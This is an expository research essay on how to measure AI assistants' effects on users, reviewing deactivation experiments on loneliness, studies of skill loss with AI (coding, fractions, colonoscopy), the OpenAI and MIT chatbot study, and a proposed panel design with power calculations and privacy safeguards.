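Suppose Marta asks the assistant five practical questions a day, and would otherwise have asked another person one in five of them. Over two weeks, the log would contain 70 questions, and she would have had 14 fewer exchanges with people. The log would not show which 14 questions she would have asked a person. A neighbor she would have visited with a question also loses that contact, and may not use an assistant at all.

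Measuring how much people use AI wouldn't have identified those affected either. The effect on loneliness didn't depend significantly on how many minutes a day people used ChatGPT, but it was larger among people who had started using it earlier. A company knows how old its accounts are, so it could start by studying the users with the oldest ones.

Both results need caution, because comparing effects between groups takes far more people than estimating an average effect. If the researchers had simply split the sample into heavier and lighter users, the effects in the two halves would have had to differ by about 0.18 to be statistically significant. That is nearly twice the average effect, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who started early, and people who signed up for ChatGPT years ago may differ from newer users in age,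 occupation or number of friends.

### Questions that used to go to people

When asked what had changed during the break, some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. AI can displace this kind of contact even for people who don't treat it as a friend. A person can get a recipe from an AI or from their mother, but a phone call to their mother also includes news about the family.

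Students described the same process in interviews two years earlier. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities. Thirteen said that AI now often came between people asking for help and people giving it. Some students passed a classmate's question to ChatGPT and sent back the answer, while others told the classmate to ask ChatGPT instead. One student said that if ChatGPT could solve a problem, he usually no longer asked a friend, though he found help from friends more comforting.

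Another student in the study had never used generative AI, but when she asked her friends for a hint, they sent her code it had written. If she lost something by this, neither an AI company's logs nor the deactivation experiment could have shown it, because she had no account to track or deactivate.

Interviews with 17 volunteers can't show how common this is. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in an experiment. In it, 248 office workers and other knowledge workers read descriptions of work tasks, some done with AI and others without it. Participants were less inclined to ask a colleague for help after reading about tasks done with AI, especially brainstorming. The reduction was smaller when colleagues could see the AI being used in a shared workspace.

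These were intentions in imagined situations, and people may act differently at work. Still, the result fits the accounts from the deactivation experiment, where people brainstormed with colleagues once they had no assistant.

Asking people for help has drawbacks as well, which is partly why an assistant is attractive. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea went without language models for four working days and wrote a diary entry when they felt the urge to use one. They expected other people to find their questions tiresome. One was afraid of being called a "finger prince", slang for someone who bothers others with questions whose answers are easy to look up. But some did ask people, and two found the help better than what they got from AI.

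Coworkers who get fewer questions may also be glad of the time. Chow and colleagues note that constant requests for help can exhaust the people who answer them. A full account of displacement would include this benefit, which is also missing from the assistant's log.

### Weak points in the experiment

Participants reported their own loneliness and knew how long their break was, so someone twelve days in may look for signs that it is doing them good. Giving the comparison group a one-day break makes the purpose of the study harder to guess, but it doesn't hide from participants which group they are in.

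If people had been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, we might expect their reported mood to improve too, but it didn't improve significantly. This is only weak evidence against such bias. The estimate for emotional state at the follow-up has a rough 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so an improvement as large as the drop in loneliness could have gone undetected.

A more specific worry is that more people dropped out of the one-day group. In that group, 74.3% completed the main study's final survey, compared with 85.9% in the two-week group. Giving the comparison group a short break was meant to prevent such a gap, and the gap was only about two percentage points in the Facebook and Instagram experiments. Pay may explain why it was larger in the AI experiment, where the long break paid 14 times as much as the short one, compared with six times as much in the earlier experiments.

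Suppose the one-day group had kept as many people as the two-week group. The extra people would have made up about 13.5% of the one-day group's respondents at the end. If they were 0.25 standard deviations less lonely than the rest of their group, after adjusting for earlier answers, the effect of the break would shrink by about a third. For the effect to disappear, they would have to be about 0.75 standard deviations less lonely, which seems like a large difference for a few weeks.

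Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that accounts for the earlier answers of people who dropped out. The method assumes that, given those answers, dropping out was unrelated to how lonely people became. Their registered plan was to compare the first survey with the last, but they analyzed all the surveys together instead. They report that an analysis closer to the plan, weighted to correct for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and in the same direction.

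Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81% complied fully. If the break had no effect on the rest, its effect on those who complied fully would be about 0.10/0.81, or 0.12.

Another limitation is that everyone in the study was willing to quit for $40 a week, as were only 2,895 of the 7,900 people screened. Those who would have wanted $200 probably include many who depend on AI for their jobs, or who talk to it because they have nobody else. A break might have done them more harm than good. Participants in the Facebook and Instagram experiments were even less typical of users, since under 1% of the people invited completed them.

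OpenAI partly funded the study through a grant, but the researchers had decided to study ChatGPT before they received it, and they state that the company had no role in the design or analysis. A sponsor would also be more likely to favor a result that made its product look harmless.

### Less AI or less screen time

The result might also have little to do with AI's answers. People who can't use an assistant may spend less time at a screen and more time with others, as they might after giving up any other app. Some participants said they had turned their attention toward other people, which fits this explanation and the idea that they needed help equally well.

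Working time didn't change significantly, so people don't seem to have socialized more simply because they worked less. The lack of a link with daily minutes also counts slightly against freed time as the explanation. Assistants usually save time, so giving one up may leave less time for friends. In the study by Oh and colleagues, one participant worked overtime or rearranged her schedule because tasks took longer than she expected.

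Zhao and colleagues also tested whether socializing could explain the drop in loneliness. People who socialized more and became more satisfied with their social lives tended to become less lonely, which is consistent with displacement. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers randomized only the break, so people may have socialized more because they felt less lonely.

Phone tracking of the kind used in the Facebook and Instagram experiments could show whether people who gave up AI spent less time on their devices or only moved their questions to a search engine. Location data or reports from friends could help check how much they saw other people. Until someone collects such data, the evidence of extra socializing has the same weakness as the self-reports in the first Facebook study, which suggested more time offline than phone tracking later found.

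### A disagreement with the logs at follow-up

Two weeks after the break, people who had gone without AI for 14 days reported less AI use than the one-day group did. Among the 172 people in the two-week group who shared their usage data, ChatGPT use was lower than before the experiment. However, the difference between the two groups' logged use wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison between groups is more reliable than a comparison of use before and after the break, because everyone's use may have changed between May and July for unrelated reasons, such as university terms ending or people going on holiday. Some participants may have overstated how much they had cut down, particularly after being paid to quit, or the logs may have come from too few people to show a modest change. The logs also covered only ChatGPT, so they would not show changes in the use of Gemini or Claude.

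If AI use really did return to much the same level in both groups, the lasting drop in loneliness is harder to explain. People may have renewed some friendships during the break, or learned that their colleagues didn't mind being asked for help. They could have kept up those friendships and kept asking colleagues after the assistant came back. Increases in autonomy (the feeling of being free to decide what one does) and in people's sense of competence also appeared only at the follow-up.

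A desire to give the expected answer may have led people to say they felt less lonely, just as it led them to say they had cut down on AI. Researchers can use logs to check only the claim about AI use. A later follow-up might help, since this desire should weaken with time after the experiment.

### What takes the assistant's place

The effect of giving up AI depends on what people do instead. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot has no fixed effect on people, because any effect is a difference from some alternative. The same chatbot can be better for someone than brooding alone but worse than talking to a sympathetic spouse.

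One of Tappin's examples is Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment. In a four-week trial, its users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. But waiting for treatment they know is available can be stressful for people, so Therabot may have looked better than it would have against no treatment at all. A waiting list may still be the right comparison for people who would otherwise have spent months waiting for a therapist.

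Researchers choose the alternative to AI in experiments like that one, while participants in a deactivation experiment find their own. This is closer to what Tappin considers the right comparison for judging AI's effect on society, which is whatever people would have been doing otherwise. Marta could take her letter to a neighbor, search for a template, write it badly or not write it at all. The measured effect is an average over all these choices.

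That average may describe hardly anyone. Suppose a fifth of participants replaced the assistant with other people, and the rest used search engines or did without. An average drop in loneliness of 0.10 could then be a drop of 0.5 in the first group and none in the second. A company would want to know who was in the first group, but neither the average nor the logs would identify them. Asking participants each day where they had turned for help would help identify them.

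Some of the alternatives also work only for a short break. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues put off tasks until the four days were over and stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. People can live with such compromises for a while, but over a year they might keep someone from being promoted, and a survey of only hours worked wouldn't measure the decline in quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that encourage contact with others, and don't recommend that people give up AI altogether.

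The alternatives to AI also depend on whether other people use it. Participants in the experiment gave up AI while their friends and colleagues kept it. If a whole office stopped at once, people might ask each other far more questions than one person who stops alone would, and the effect on loneliness could be larger. Where almost everyone uses AI, the effect could be smaller, because a person who turns to a friend may be told to ask ChatGPT. Tappin makes a similar point about a friend who once would have answered the phone but is now busy with their own chatbot.

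The EU's AI Act, as Tappin points out, bans manipulative techniques that lead someone to make a harmful decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". As far as Tappin can tell, neither the act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without any AI, with a different AI or with advice from a friend. A court with a complete log of the conversation would still have to choose one of these comparisons.

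## Skills tested with the assistant switched off

Researchers can also take an assistant away for a few minutes and test what people can do without it. Usage logs don't measure this, because they record only what a person and the assistant produce together, which can improve while the person's own ability declines.

Suppose Marta writes a formal letter every week, and an examiner marks her letters out of 100. The table gives her average scores before and after six months of regular AI use.

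| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 75 | 85 |
| Alone, if her skill fades | 60 | 50 |
| Alone, if she learns from the assistant | 60 | 70 |

The log contains only the letters scored in the first row, and their scores rise by 10 points in either case. If Marta sends the assistant's drafts unchanged, the first row measures only the assistant's writing, and a newer model could raise the score without any change in her.

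Testing a user's letter writing without the assistant in January and July would help, but the results could still mislead. If her score rose from 60 to 62, she would seem to have benefited. But if she would have reached 70 by writing her own letters for those six months, using the assistant left her 8 points lower. Researchers who study learning therefore need a comparison group that practices without AI.

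*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that logs don't show whether a user is applying an old skill or trying to acquire a new one. The difference matters because coursework makes up about one in eight conversations on one major assistant.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

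The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the other group on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, but the rough 95% interval is wide, from 0.2 to 1.3, because each group had only 26 people. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance.

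The session would have looked successful in the assistant's log. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. People without AI also made more errors, and fixing them was probably good practice, since the two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding bugs.

The log did contain some clues about who was learning. Four people who only had the assistant write code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write their code and then asked how the code worked, and they averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. A classifier could look for such questions, but these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked how the code worked may have been more curious to begin with.

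Asking people how hard they found the work may not reveal much either. In an experiment described in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers read code with and without AI while responding to a touch signal, a standard measure of mental workload. They reacted 11.2% more slowly with AI, and the extra workload continued into a test without it, yet they rated the difficulty about the same. Most did so well on the test that it couldn't show whether their understanding had suffered, so a test of unaided skill has to be hard enough for people to make mistakes.

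Developers now also use coding agents, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that the agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also give up more easily after using AI. In three experiments with 1,222 participants, a randomly chosen group could get help from GPT-5 with a series of problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

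| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the fraction experiments, the AI group solved more problems than the control group while the assistant was available. The group's usage log would have covered only that period and ended with a run of correct answers.

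In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from GPT-5. The AI group therefore probably kept more of its weakest members. For the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand without AI, and the gap in solved problems fell from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20.

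Performance also seemed to depend on how people had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

But the 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%. They had practiced alone, like the control group, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints, although all the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems beforehand.

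The experiments don't establish lasting damage, because participants used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterward. The control group had just worked through the earlier problems alone, so some of its advantage may have come from recent practice. People who skipped problems may have been annoyed at losing the assistant, and might have persisted as usual an hour later.

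### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is how often the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

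*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

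The detection rate in AI-assisted procedures was 25.3%. A log from the AI system would contain only these procedures. If a hospital compared them with procedures done on days when the system was off, AI would seem to have raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, although the rate was 3.1 points lower than before anyone had used AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing doctors using AI with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

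AI may not have caused the drop. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program, so the centers could see more patients from the waiting list. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

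A Norwegian trial supports the idea that any effect is temporary. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) of at least 5 millimeters.

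| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, after adjusting for differences between patients and doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover once it is permanently removed.

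The trials also measured different things, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

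### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

People also use assistants to learn about everyday subjects, with no teacher to notice what they miss. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. Participants spent at least 10 minutes a day on the subject for eight days, kept a daily diary of how they looked for information, and took a knowledge test at the end. The Google group had to switch off the AI summaries above search results.

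The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 on the test and the Google group 12.86, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The reported *p*-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, which counts a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. The groups differed more on two individual questions. On one, 57% of the ChatGPT group interpreted a nutrition label correctly, compared with 95% of the Google group, although the groups had done about equally well on that question beforehand. But the researchers compared many questions, which makes a chance difference on one or two more likely.

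Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google completed the study, so dropout could have biased the comparison in either direction.

The diaries suggest how ChatGPT logs could overstate what users learn. People described taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan or shopping list, in 47% of the ChatGPT entries and 6% of the Google entries. They reported learning general principles in 66% of the ChatGPT entries and 97% of the Google entries. Yet they were satisfied at the end of their search in 88% and 89% of entries, respectively, so satisfaction ratings would have shown almost no difference.

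The diaries also recorded learning outside the chat. One ChatGPT user compared its advice with the labels on food in the pantry, a step the log would not have shown.

### Making sure the assistant is off

A diary study is useful only if participants write their own entries. Mittal and colleagues told participants not to use AI for theirs and disabled copying and pasting in the survey. One researcher checked the entries every day, gave feedback, and removed people who kept submitting poor ones. Participants also had to upload screenshots from their learning sessions and comment on them.

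These safeguards make cheating harder but don't rule it out. Someone can retype an AI-written entry from another screen, and an AI agent that controls a browser can type it directly. A screenshot shows that a person used the assigned tool, but it doesn't show who wrote the diary. People assigned to ChatGPT may also be more tempted to cheat, since they already have it open. Researchers could ask for short spoken entries, or phone a random sample of participants to ask about what they had written, though both would make taking part more work.

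Skill tests have the same problem. In the first pilot of the Trio study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Scores on unsupervised tests can rise while students' skills decline. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones.

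### When practice with AI helps

In several experiments, people did better on their own after practicing with AI. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan summarizes, access to an assistant raised 211 students' scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they worked without the assistant.

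Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practice empathic communication. The participants wrote the replies themselves, and an AI judged and guided their attempts. Their performance improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

The difference between these results and the harmful ones seems to be whether people still do the part of the work they are trying to learn. The best test is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, because it randomly assigned the type of help. Practice scores rose by 48% with an ordinary chatbot, but scores on a later exam without AI were 17% lower than in the control group. With a version that gave hints instead of solutions, practice scores rose by 127%, and the researchers found no clear loss on the exam. A log would have shown better practice scores with both versions, but not the exam scores.

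Less help isn't always better, though. In a trial with 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues, direct feedback led to revisions far more often than prompts that only asked students to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with those prompts. Hints also can't make people think, since people can keep asking until the hints add up to an answer. Fan notes that no trial in the review randomly assigned how people used the help, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

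It is also unclear how far these lessons apply to jobs. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained without it. Perhaps seeing AI mark growths teaches beginners what to look for. But the study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

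### Skills nobody needs again

Losing a skill may do no harm if the person never needs it again. Few people regret being slower at long division than their grandparents, and someone who always has an assistant may have better uses for their time than learning to write formal letters.

This objection is right about many skills, but whether it holds depends on the level of skill as well as the subject. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) presents an economic model in which AI replaces intermediate skills. In the model, basic knowledge stays valuable because people need it to direct and check AI, and advanced expertise stays valuable for designing and supervising complex systems. But people usually need intermediate skills before they can become experts, and if those skills no longer earn anything, fewer people may practice them for long enough.

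Liu and colleagues argue that a calculator can do arithmetic with fractions, but students who don't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. Willingness to keep trying is also harder to hand over to an assistant than any single task, because people need it to learn whatever comes next.

Some skills matter because the assistant is sometimes absent or wrong. The Polish patients who came on days without AI depended on what their doctors could see unaided. Programmers who let AI write their code may still have to find its mistakes, and the AI group in the Trio study did worst at this.

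A company could therefore ask users which abilities they want to keep, and test those with the assistant off. To test whether people can supervise AI, researchers should leave the assistant on, plant a mistake in its work, and see whether people find it. Marta may be happy never to write a formal letter alone again, but she still needs to spot the error if the assistant drafts a complaint about the heating that also gives notice on her apartment.

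## Joining logs to surveys and trials: the OpenAI and MIT study and a fuller design

Logs, surveys and experiments each miss something that another can measure, so combining them makes sense. The best-known attempt is a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI analyzed the logs of ordinary ChatGPT users and surveyed some of them, and the MIT team ran a four-week trial.

### Logs and a pop-up survey

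For the log analysis, Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers. Five broad ones checked each conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence on ChatGPT. When one of these flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers checked it for more specific signs, such as a user expressing affection.

The researchers paid most attention to Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they selected the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and followed them until the end of the roughly three-month study. About 6,000 of these heavy users spoke mostly English. Most of them triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations, but a few triggered it in more than half.

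Because the labels were tied to accounts, the researchers could also look for trends over time. Among people with at least 14 days of use, signs of emotion mostly held steady or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behavior or something in those people's lives caused the increase.

The 11-question survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website in November 2024. Of the 4,076 people who answered, 1,743 were heavy voice users and the rest came from a random sample of voice users. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality.

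For about 400 people, the researchers had both survey answers and enough English conversations to classify. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support, so the conversation labels reflect something about how people relate to ChatGPT. But the survey asked mainly about people's view of ChatGPT, and even the linked records contain little about how those people were doing.

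The pop-up survey also reached only people who opened the product, so those who had quit could not answer. It missed some current users too, because it ran only on the website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

### Nine groups, all using ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on accounts the researchers had created for them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or none set). They measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use of it.

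Unlike the log analysis, the trial could compare people's answers at the start and end, and random assignment let the researchers attribute differences between groups to the voice or the topic. However, only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished the trial.

In the widely reported first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed, after adjustment for how long each person had used ChatGPT. That adjustment is risky because the voice could change how long people use ChatGPT. Suppose an engaging voice keeps almost everyone talking for 20 minutes a day, but only lonely people type for that long. Looking only at people who used ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day would then compare almost all the talkers with just the lonely typists, and the voice would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect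 on loneliness.

The updated paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

### Why the link with heavy use isn't causal

The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum. The link between time and outcomes is therefore observational evidence, like that from a panel survey, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

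In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argue that people who were already lonely or distressed probably chatted more. They also doubt that so little use could do much harm, since participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

Their explanation doesn't fit the results for socializing very well. People who socialized less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, but they also tended to socialize more by the end, so their starting point should have made heavy use look slightly better, if anything. Instead, longer use was associated with a decline in socializing (r = −0.217), which accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much people changed.

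Ophir and colleagues recommend analyzing changes in people's scores instead of their final scores. That correlation already uses changes. And in a model that includes the starting score, the choice makes no difference to the estimated effect of use:

final score = *c* × starting score + *g* × use

final score − starting score = (*c* − 1) × starting score + *g* × use

The coefficient *g* is the same in both equations. Neither equation accounts for events during the month, which are a more serious problem, as they are in panel surveys. Someone stuck at home with the flu would see fewer friends and might chat more. A better test, which Ophir and colleagues also recommend, is to assign the amount of use at random, for example by asking some people to chat for 5 minutes a day and others for 30.

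The trial also had no group that went without AI, which Phang and colleagues list among the things they would change. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialized less. Either change could have come from the season, from answering questionnaires or from ChatGPT. In a week-long trial of an AI companion by De Freitas and colleagues, people who only answered questions about loneliness also became less lonely.

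All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the lack of differences between them doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect. The same limitation applies to Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold chatbots. Loneliness could have fallen during the month and still ended up higher than it would have been without ChatGPT.

### A fuller design

A company could learn more with the same methods by following ordinary users on their own accounts. It would email a random sample of account holders, including some who had recently become inactive, and explain which records it wanted to link and why. If 2,000 adults agreed, their existing logs would show how they used the assistant before they knew about the study.

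Phang and colleagues found that emotional use is concentrated among a few people, and a random sample would include only about 20 people from the heaviest 1% of users. The company could invite more of these heavy users, perhaps 500, and give each less weight when calculating averages for all users.

Three-quarters of the panel, chosen at random, would get five mood prompts a day for two weeks, or 105,000 prompts in total. If participants used the assistant for 4% of their waking time, as Marta does, about 4,200 of those prompts would arrive during a session. If 1.9% of those sessions were about relationships or personal reflection, only about 80 prompts would arrive during such a session.

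The study would therefore also need to send survey prompts after sessions, perhaps after every session on a personal topic and one in ten of the others. Analysts should keep these answers separate from the answers to prompts sent at random times, because the moments when people use the assistant are a biased sample of their day. Comparing the two sets would show how much more often people open the assistant when they feel low, which the company needs to know to interpret its logs.

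Anyone who sent no messages for 30 days would get a survey by email. On the same day, a randomly chosen person who was still active would get the same questions, so the time of year couldn't explain a difference in their answers. About a quarter of the people in the second Character.AI survey had quit within a year. At that rate, the panel would include roughly 490 people who quit.

At the end of the year, the company would randomly assign half of the panel to two weeks without AI assistants. The break should come last because it may change how people use the assistant afterward, as deactivating Facebook changed how people later used Facebook. Researchers could use the linked logs to check who had stayed off the company's own product during the break. They could also check whether the break affected people who had mostly asked for recipes differently from people who had mostly discussed their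 relationships.

### How many people the study needs

The effects of the earlier breaks and chats were often around 0.1 standard deviations, so a useful trial has to be able to detect an effect of that size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

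*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after the trial. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *d* = 0.1 and no earlier scores, *n* is about 1,570. If earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, they explain 49% of the variation, and *n* falls to about 800.

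| What the study should detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.1, with no earlier scores | 1,570 |
| An effect of 0.1, with earlier scores (*r* = 0.7) | 800 |
| The same, if 19% of the break group keep using AI and get no benefit | 1,220 |
| A difference of 0.1 between the effects on heavier and lighter users (*r* = 0.7) | 3,200 |
| A severe harm that becomes twice as common, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 a year | 235,000 |

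If a panel of 2,000 were split in half and four-fifths of each group finished, each group would have 800 people, just enough for the second row. The panel would be too small for the third row, which uses the share of people who didn't fully comply in the two-week ChatGPT break, and far too small to find out reliably which kinds of users benefit most from a break.

The recruitment target also has to allow for dropout. Only 39% of the people recruited for the OpenAI and MIT trial finished. At that rate, a study would have to recruit about 2,070 people per group to end up with 800.

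That trial had about 327 people in each of its three modes (text, neutral voice and engaging voice). If earlier scores correlated at 0.7 with final ones, the formula gives the trial 80% power only for differences between two modes of about 0.16 standard deviations or more, so its null result does not rule out an effect of 0.1.

### Harms too rare for a panel

If an assistant caused a severe harm, such as a psychotic episode, in 1 of every 10,000 users each year, it would harm 90,000 people among 900 million users. A panel of 2,000 users would have an average of 0.2 cases a year, and an 82% chance of having none in a given year.

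If the panel had no cases, the company still couldn't conclude much. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the rate *p* at which an empty year would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.15%

Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/*n*, which gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%. With this panel, researchers could have ruled out only rates more than about 15 times the true one.

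A single psychotic episode wouldn't tell researchers much either, since people also have them without AI. To tell whether the assistant had doubled a background rate of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need 235,000 people per group (the last row of the table) and would have to keep one group away from AI for a year.

Starting with the people who were harmed is much more efficient. A panel would need 3 million users to find 300 cases of such a harm. Hospitals could instead ask patients to donate their chat logs as they recover, as Morrin proposes. Researchers could then compare those logs with logs from similar people who stayed well.

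Message timestamps would help show whether heavy use began before or after the symptoms. Something else could still have caused both, and the comparison would miss patients who died or refused. Companies can also start from their logs and pick out unusual conversations among billions. A panel is better suited to common, modest effects, such as a slight rise in loneliness among millions of people, which neither a hospital nor a classifier would detect.

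### More surveillance

The most obvious objection is that a company worried about its effect on users would respond by collecting more data about them. Mood reports joined to private chats would be very sensitive, and a leak or a court order could expose them.

Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting less data and storing the mood reports separately from the logs. Phang and colleagues kept only labels from ordinary users' conversations. They obtained explicit consent for the trial, where they wanted to analyze individuals in detail, and they argue that users should have to opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being. In the fuller design, a university could hold the mood reports and the company could hold the logs, with a scrambled identifier to link them. Participants could agree to share labels and session times but not text, and they could leave and have their data deleted.

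These protections cover the 2,000 people in the study but not everyone else. Once a company has learned from volunteers how patterns of use relate to mood, it could estimate the mood of all its users, including those who never agreed to this. It might use the estimates to offer help, or to choose when someone is most likely to buy a subscription. To address this, the company would have to promise to use the results only for averages over large groups, and let someone outside the company check that it does.

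### Volunteers, reactivity and cost

People who agree to share their logs and answer prompts will differ from people who don't, as the donors in the Character.AI study did. A company can adjust for differences in usage because, unlike outside researchers, it can see how much everyone uses the product. If heavy users make up 10% of all users but 5% of volunteers, analysts can give each heavy user in the sample double weight. This won't correct for reasons for declining that the log doesn't record, such as reluctance to discuss depression.

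Randomly varying the payment for joining would help with those. The company could offer $50 to half of the people it invites and $150 to the other half. If the larger payment brought in more people and the volunteers' average well-being differed between the two groups, that would suggest that people who need more persuading differ in well-being. The payment amount would also be a variable that affects whether people join but has little direct effect on how they feel, which the correction for donors lacked.

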